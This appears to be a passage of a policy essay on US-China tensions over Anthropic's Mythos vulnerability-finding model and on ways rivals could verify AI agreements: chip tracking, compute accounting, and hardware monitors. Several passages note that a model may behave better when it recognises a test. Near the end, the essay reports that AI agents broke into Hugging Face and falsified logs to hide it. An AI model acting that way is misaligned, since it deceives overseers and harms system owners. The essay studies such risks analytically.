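Repairs also protect a rival that uses the same software. Anyone in China who installed the corrected version of FFmpeg benefited from Mythos's work. But Glasswing's partners were mostly securing their own products, so they had little reason to look for flaws in software that only Chinese organisations used, or to report any they found.

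In September Anthropic published a threat report about a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program". Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates in Hunan. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A Glasswing partner could have run much the same search and described it as defensive.

### Chinese reactions from April to September

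ChinaTalk found that Chinese technology commentators in April mostly respected Mythos, if slightly grudgingly. Few loudly doubted Anthropic's claims, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls and some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". GeekPark, an outlet for entrepreneurs, ran an op-ed defending the decision to withhold the model. Its subsidiary Founder Park was more hostile, and imagined Anthropic selling protection to organisations that shared its values and serving the highest payers first. Founder Park's readers start companies and stood to lose if the best models were no longer on general sale. Cyber Zen Heart, an influential technology account, saw both real concern about safety and an attempt to gain pricing power.

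These writers were more interested in business than in an American attack, although ChinaTalk's selection also included the view that Glasswing put China at a disadvantage. At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relayed a New York Times report. The request is weak evidence of fear, because a government could want Mythos to repair its own networks, to attack someone else's or to help its companies catch up.

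Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, objected much more directly on 24 June. He warned of "one-way transparency" if American organisations could scan critical systems with a model like Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable (*China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, Reuters report in The Straits Times, 2026). *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and complained that China had been shut out of Glasswing. He said a Chinese equivalent would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability".

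Zhou used the same speech to promote his company's products. He unveiled Tulongfeng, which he called "China's version of Mythos", and a second tool that automates defence. His company, 360, said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify these claims. Zhou also sits on China's top political advisory body, which gave him a reason to present his product as a national need. He admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic capability, but this helped his sales pitch, since 360 was offering to make up the difference with security expertise and automated tools. He also said that AI of this kind could serve both defence and attack.

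Chinese officials were also worried in private, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 August based on unnamed sources. OODA Loop's summary, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, says that officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied it to China for normal purposes. They were also considering a list of countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit*. In this case, the report comes closest to evidence of how Chinese officials privately judged the threat. But it appeared seven weeks before Xi was due in Washington, when it could also have strengthened Beijing's bargaining position.

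Later that month a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV attacked Anthropic. It said the United States would have to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before AI talks could take place, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, was the most senior official to name Mythos. In September he cited it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen runs China's intelligence service and secret police, so a growing foreign threat supports his claim to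 money and authority. He did not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing denies conducting. The cyber threat was only one of six risks he listed, and the first was AI's threat to political and ideological security.

### What else had changed by June

The tone hardened between April and September, but the speakers also changed. The early ones were business writers, and the later ones were a security entrepreneur and an intelligence chief, who might have said much the same in April. The harder tone therefore does not show that people in China gradually stopped believing the defensive label.

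News about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, had also weakened the "defensive" label before Zhou spoke. In early June the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Two of the newspaper's sources said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, although it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). If the report was right, "defensive" fairly described Glasswing but not everything the United States did with the model.

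The American government also ordered Anthropic in June to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos to every country and to all foreign nationals, citing national security. The order probably made little difference to Chinese access, since Claude was already officially unavailable in China. It also revealed little about American intentions, because a state with limited aims would keep such a model from foreigners to stop them attacking, and a state with expansive aims would do so to keep an advantage. But it showed Beijing that Washington considered even the weaker version strategically important.

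Chinese officials already distrusted American cyber policy. According to Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the NSA in August of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing the means to disrupt it. President Trump had not eased this distrust. Asked in May about his talks with Xi on cyberattacks, he said, "what they do, we do too." CSIS, in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, interpreted the remark as conceding parity between the two countries' activities. A rival that already distrusts a system's builder this much has little reason to change its mind because the system is labelled defensive.

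### Official statements since October

Beijing's most recent statements have been more general. On 8 October Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity while rejecting a report by the American company CrowdStrike, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*. CrowdStrike had reported that attackers used Chinese-developed AI penetration-testing tools against South Korean financial institutions. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, so these tools also had a defensive label, which outsiders evidently trusted no more than Zhou trusted Glasswing's.

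Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then judged that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China*. Mao replied on 4 November that AI's cyber risks were a common challenge and that the United Nations should provide the framework for new rules. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* reported that she also said China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". This was another statement of principle and contained nothing that British engineers could check.

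Russian officials have also described the threat in broad terms. In July Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, told Vesti (2026) that several Western countries were using AI for hostile purposes, though he boasted about Russia's defences. After Putin held a cybersecurity meeting on 14 October, his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that some states were trying to turn new technologies into weapons (CNews, 2026). On 2 November Peskov said that the growth of AI-assisted attacks obliged government agencies to strengthen their protection (RIA Novosti, 2026). Because these remarks are so general, they are poor evidence about Mythos in particular.

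US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue with China in November that included a channel for warning of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel could help after an accident, but China would not learn from it what the NSA was doing with Mythos.

### How AI differs from a missile shield

| | Missile defence | AI that finds software flaws |
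|---|---|---|
| Telling defence from attack | Interceptors and the missiles for a first strike are separate weapons | The same model can help with both |
| Speed of change | Installing 14 more interceptors in Alaska took about four years | New models can appear within months |
| Copying | Slow and very expensive | Much quicker, especially if a rival can use the original |
| What an outsider can observe | Silos, radars, ships and flight tests | Announcements, published repairs and any attacks it manages to trace |

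The American attack that China fears would need both missiles and interceptors. In cyberspace, one AI model could both find vulnerabilities in a rival's networks and fix those in its owner's, so a purely defensive version is much harder to define. An interceptor near a silo field can be placed where it cannot threaten other states' missiles, but location does not limit software in this way.

Anthropic could restrict what Mythos will do for a particular customer, for example by making it refuse to write attack tools. But a rival could not check that restriction from outside, just as Russia could not check the software of the launchers in Romania. If Mythos's abilities came partly from general improvements, limiting its attack skills might also require limiting its ordinary programming skills, which companies and governments would be very reluctant to give up.

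Published repairs are the best evidence of defensive use that outsiders can see. They also limit attacks, because the American government can't use a flaw against China once Chinese users have installed the repair. But an attacker needs only a few good flaws. If partners found 10,100 and someone secretly kept back 100, outsiders would see 10,000 repairs and might reasonably be impressed, but Zhou's worry would still be justified.

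American officials spent years telling Russia and China how little US interceptors could do. Anthropic, by contrast, told people exactly how strong its Mythos model was while refusing to let them use it, as Cyber Zen Heart observed. China therefore had a detailed account of the model's strengths but no way to test its limits.

AI is changing so fast that any assurance about a particular model would soon be out of date. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that advanced models could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. By contrast, the calculation about interceptors in Poland still holds after more than a decade for the speed and site it assumed.

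Fast copying also gives some reason for hope. Zhou announced his counterpart 78 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, although nobody outside China has confirmed that it matches Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu expected a comparable Chinese model by the end of 2026, and that IAPS, an American research institute, expected one in February 2027. If IAPS is right, the American lead will have lasted about ten months.

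China usually responds to a missile shield by building more missiles, since copying the shield would not restore its ability to retaliate. Those missiles then alarm Washington. If China copied Mythos, it could find and repair the flaws in its own software. Both countries could become safer if they used their models mainly for repair, but each would also have a better tool for attack. The outcome would depend on whether owners could fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. There is some mildly encouraging evidence so far. According to Martin, reports of flaws have reached record levels since June without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks.

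Restricting access to a model slows copying, for example by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Washington has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and China's Ministry of Commerce has replied that some large American companies call distillation a widely used industry technique. Founder Park noted that laboratories that fall behind cannot distil a model they cannot use. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public as a protection against attackers, but this also prolonged the American monopoly that worried Zhou.

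It is also unclear whether a Chinese Mythos would deter anyone in the way Zhou suggested. A state can display a missile without making it less effective, but if it demonstrates a software flaw, its rival can repair the flaw. A state could instead show that it is good at finding flaws in general, as Anthropic did, but its rival would still not know which networks were at risk.

### Would rivals fear any monopoly?

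In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would fear a monopoly on advanced AI regardless of what its owner intended. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state controlled such a system, it might be able to dominate every other state, perhaps by finding a way to neutralise rivals' nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the system, other states would be in danger too.

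The second possibility makes this problem worse than the security dilemma over missile defence. In the earlier example, a rival worried only about the chance that the builder was expansive, 1 − p. Let q be the chance that a well-meaning builder loses control of its AI, and suppose that this would be as bad for the rival as domination. The rival should then take countermeasures whenever

[(1 − p) + pq]L > C,

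where L is again the rival's loss and C the cost of its response. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the total risk is 0.19, almost twice the risk from hostile intentions alone. Even a rival that was certain of the builder's good intentions would face a risk of 0.1, and it should act if L were twenty times C. An assurance about purpose can raise p, but it does nothing about q. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, returned to the danger of losing control in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

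Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threatened states to sabotage a rival's AI projects, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking a monopoly, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The Chinese reactions to Mythos support the first half of this argument better than the second. Zhou said that such a powerful weapon could not be left to others alone, and he made no exception for well-meaning owners. Anthropic had also given China reason to think that at least one American company wanted a lasting lead. In May it published a paper with a favourable scenario in which the United States stayed 12 to 24 months ahead and dominated AI rule-making. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a response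 in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that the company wanted Washington to slow down China's AI development. But Chinese speakers proposed building an equivalent, gaining access or agreeing on rules, not sabotaging Anthropic. Mythos is also far from superintelligence, so one would expect milder responses.

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is another reason to doubt that a rival would sabotage an AI project. The Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own bomb, not by attacking American weapons plants. It had few means of attacking them, whereas a modern state can at least try to disrupt a data centre from a distance. Still, a rival that expects to catch up in ten months has a strong reason to wait. The argument for sabotage therefore depends heavily on whether a short lead could become permanent, for example because an advanced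 AI rapidly improved its successors.

Purpose can still matter, and political relations would affect how rivals responded to an American model. China protested much less about American radars in Japan than about the same type of radar in Korea, and Britain does not plan its forces against American missiles. Allies with access to the model would gain from its repairs and would probably fear the United States less. China might find an American monopoly intolerable, while Britain might find it only uncomfortable.

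Even a state willing to use sabotage would struggle to decide when to do it. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are training or how capable the result will be. The builder might also make its crucial advance through better software, without new construction. A rival could act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary commercial model if it acted on suspicion.

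## Proposals for monitoring AI that rivals could both trust

Satellite photographs cannot show what a data centre's computers are doing, so researchers have proposed other ways for rival states to check each other's AI. Each state would need to find out what the other side's systems are and what they do. It would also need to trust the tool that does the checking, which may be a chip, a device or an AI program that the other side helped to build.

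*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could verify an agreement if a well-funded government was trying to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of checking. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper comes from the RAND Corporation and has not had formal peer review.

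### Finding and counting the chips

Training an advanced model can take thousands of specialised chips several months, and the supply chain for those chips is narrow. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly split training across several smaller sites, none of which has to look unusual.

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

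A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it signals and time the replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A delay can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. This method reveals less than an inspector's visit, but it works only if no other device can impersonate the chip, which probably requires better protection against tampering.

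Tracking is easier when few governments have many chips, and Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help keep that number small. Beijing sees those controls as part of the rivalry. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is ordering few American chips while it tries to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China succeeds, Washington will have to count chips from factories it has no influence over.

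Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, which would give China a reason to accept monitoring.

### Accounting for what the chips did

In "compute accounting", a data centre's owner records what its chips do and shows that too little time is unaccounted for to fit a forbidden training run. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and a forbidden run needs a million. If the owner can account for 97 per cent of the time, only 648,000 chip-hours remain, which is too few. But if better methods halve the chip-hours needed to train the same model, the remainder is enough. Ten data centres with the same gap could also pool more than six million unexplained chip-hours.

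The rival also has to know that the register is true. It could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, 60 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 45 per cent. Even that exceeds the 39 per cent that was enough to deter the builder from cheating in the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model. But the reruns would need a data centre that both sides trusted with secret code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

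They find another method, slowing the connections between groups of chips, especially promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links internally but a very slow link to everything else. An outside link of 10 megabytes per second would be plenty for answering users' questions, since even 100,000 words per second would use less than a tenth of it. But training a model with 100 billion parameters across many groups could mean exchanging 200 gigabytes at each step, which would take five and a half hours. At that rate, 100,000 exchanges would take more than 60 years. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but not the code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so the two sides would have to revise the limit regularly.

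These proposals work best for very large projects. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that monitoring does not intrude on smaller ones. But an intelligence agency needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than its maker needed to train it, so the rules would miss much of what worried Chinese officials about Mythos. To cover finished models, inspectors would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) inside one data centre, and monitoring that centre closely.

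A rival would also have little warning of a violation. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and a monthly audit catches it after 30, the rival has two months to respond, compared with the roughly four years Washington had with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. In two months the rival could protest or retaliate, but it could not build a large data centre.

### Asking the people who work there

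Large AI projects employ many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods most ready for use, because they need no new technology, but warn that their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will report it that year is 87 per cent. With 20 hand-picked people who each have a 0.1 per cent chance, the figure falls to 2 per cent. A government that punishes informants' families could easily push it lower.

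Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, and the odds of detecting a violation depend heavily on whether they are right. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, independently of the rest, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a state that chose its staff very carefully might defeat whistleblowers, interviews and foreign spies together. If those three human layers always succeeded or failed together, and the three technical layers did too, the state would escape detection one time in four.

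The table sets out what each method still needs, according to the two reports, and what the owner would expose.

| Method | What it still needs | What the owner exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Permission to enter | The layout and size of its data centres |
| Chips reporting their location | More secure chips | An approximate location |
| Slower links between groups of chips | Minor engineering changes and physical access | Its wiring, but not its code |
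| Rerunning declared jobs | A data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
| Devices that tap the network | Design, manufacture and testing against attack | Data passing between chips, if the device leaks |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Legal protection and access to staff | Anything the staff know |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but they also say that most of the methods need years of research. Both can be true because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. Relying on access worsens the transparency–security trade-off, however, because many of the methods that would protect the owner's secrets do not work yet.

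### What a test can show about a model

Rival states might also want to test each other's models. The tester has to know that it is examining the model the owner uses, and each side has to protect its secrets. A technique called confidential computing could help with both. The chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's sensitive data. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government.

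Even perfect security would not guarantee good tests. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is so young that many important properties may remain impossible to verify effectively. Baker and colleagues similarly say that inspectors might prove a model scored below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but someone would still have to show that the limit addressed the danger.

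Tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it tends to do. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has the ability, but one that refuses may comply when the request is worded differently. Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 requests to attack a hospital. At 95 per cent confidence, it could still comply with as many as 0.1 per cent of such requests, or 1,000 in a million. Even that figure assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a test. The owner could also retrain the model the next day, and the results might no longer apply.

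Scher and Thiergart discuss designing models to refuse to help anyone violate international agreements. They think a few years of research could probably achieve this for 2024 models, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A rival would still have to verify that the models refuse, and it would have only the same imperfect tests.

### A monitor built into the hardware

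Human inspectors who check whether a state is complying inevitably learn other things too, and they can't forget them afterwards. Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to avoid this problem. A secure processor beside an AI chip would check the chip's work against agreed rules and report only the result. It might compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared, or restrict which other chips the AI chip could communicate with. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

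In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, and then attach it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues were more cautious the following year, writing that many verification technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

The processor would in effect be a third party, but each side would distrust one made by the other's companies. If an American company supplied the processors for Chinese data centres, Chinese officials would worry that the processors could copy their models, send information abroad or switch off the chips in a crisis. If a Chinese company made them, American officials would worry that the processors would report compliance whatever the chips were doing.

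Chip features meant to help the United States detect smuggling could plausibly make China worry about spying. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, citing proposals by American legislators for location tracking. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. China may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips.

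Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with devices that can enforce rules as well as monitor compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This would make it harder for one government to shut down another's computers on its own. But a government that feared a hidden switch would also have to believe that the approval system could not be bypassed.

An AI program could also act as the monitor, reading a rival's secret code, answering one agreed question about it, and then erasing everything it had read. Scher and Thiergart think this could be very useful for checking complicated properties, but only if AI technology develops favourably. Such a monitor could help keep the code secret, but to trust it, both sides would have to know how it would behave when nobody was watching, which is the property that tests are worst at showing.

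### Building something that neither side controls

The two sides could develop the device together, so that each side's engineers would understand the design and could object to anything suspicious. The side with less chip expertise might still fear it had missed something. Both sides would also have to agree on a factory and guard the devices from there to the data centre.

Baker and colleagues recommend open designs for the most important security features, so that anyone could examine them. But an open design doesn't show whether a factory followed it, so the paper's list of unsolved research problems includes how to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design.

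Random selection can help with the factory problem. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 devices and has secretly altered 100 of them. If the buyer takes apart 300 at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one altered device. The supplier cannot know in advance which ones the buyer will choose. But the buyer still has to recognise the alteration, and a hidden function in the original design would be in every device, so examining more of them would add little.

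Each side could also install its own device and check separately. Deceiving both devices would be harder than deceiving one, but a second device would double the opportunities for leaks and produce more false alarms. If each device wrongly reports a violation in 2 per cent of months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 22 per cent with one device and 38 per cent with two. The governments would need a way to settle such cases, as the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission tried to do for missile defences.

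These remedies work best in combination. A jointly designed device that both sides could sample and test would be much harder to corrupt than one from a single supplier. But neither report shows that Chinese officials would accept such a device, and they may find the proposal less persuasive coming from RAND, which does much of its work for the American government.

### Why uranium is easier to check

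Nuclear inspectors often do not have to trust any one party's equipment, because a second laboratory can repeat a measurement with a different instrument. For example, they can measure how much of a uranium sample is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, while weapons usually need around 90 per cent. The proportion stays the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, and a government cannot change it overnight.

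Chip counts and power readings have some of these advantages, since both sides can repeat them with their own equipment. Tests of a model's behaviour have fewer. If two laboratories run the same test on the same model and get the same result, this shows only that they ran the test correctly. The model may still behave differently outside the test, in which case both laboratories will have drawn the same wrong conclusion about it.

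Nuclear inspection resembles AI monitoring more closely when inspectors are checking a warhead. Its owner will not let a rival measure it freely, because the measurements could reveal the design. Scientists therefore developed the "information barrier", a box that measures the warhead but keeps the data secret and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway built one together. The rival still has to trust the box, and to make that easier nuclear scientists have proposed much the same remedies as AI researchers, including joint design and random selection.

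The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype of such a box around a 1970s processor because experts can examine its few thousand transistors in detail. Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that the United States now lets China buy, has about 80 billion transistors. The monitor beside an AI chip could be much simpler than the chip itself, which is a good argument for keeping the two separate, but it would have to follow far more activity than a box with two lights does.

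### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

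Verification has not appeared on the announced agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Common testing methods could eventually help with verification, because inspectors would need tests that both governments accepted. But sharing methods does not give either government access to the other's models. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, considered an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

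The most notable exchange since September was Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because a rival that detects a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer considered the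 decision carefully or just approved a computer's recommendation. The understanding is therefore a statement of purpose, which is one of the weakest forms of assurance.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. He gave no details of the rules and did not say when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

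Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first AI talks in September, and the two governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November and that officials had mostly relied on direct contact between senior figures.

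Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work well, both governments will need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, a shared threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the reports. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a message from Washington that it had not meant to attack would not be evidence of an accident, because Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack.

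A technical record of the agent's actions would be more convincing, provided that neither the agent nor its owner could have altered it. Agents built with OpenAI's models tried to hide their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by falsifying logs. A separate device that both sides had examined could keep a more trustworthy record. Recording incidents this way would be a much smaller task than monitoring every large training run, and it would let Washington and Beijing test such devices before relying on them for anything larger.
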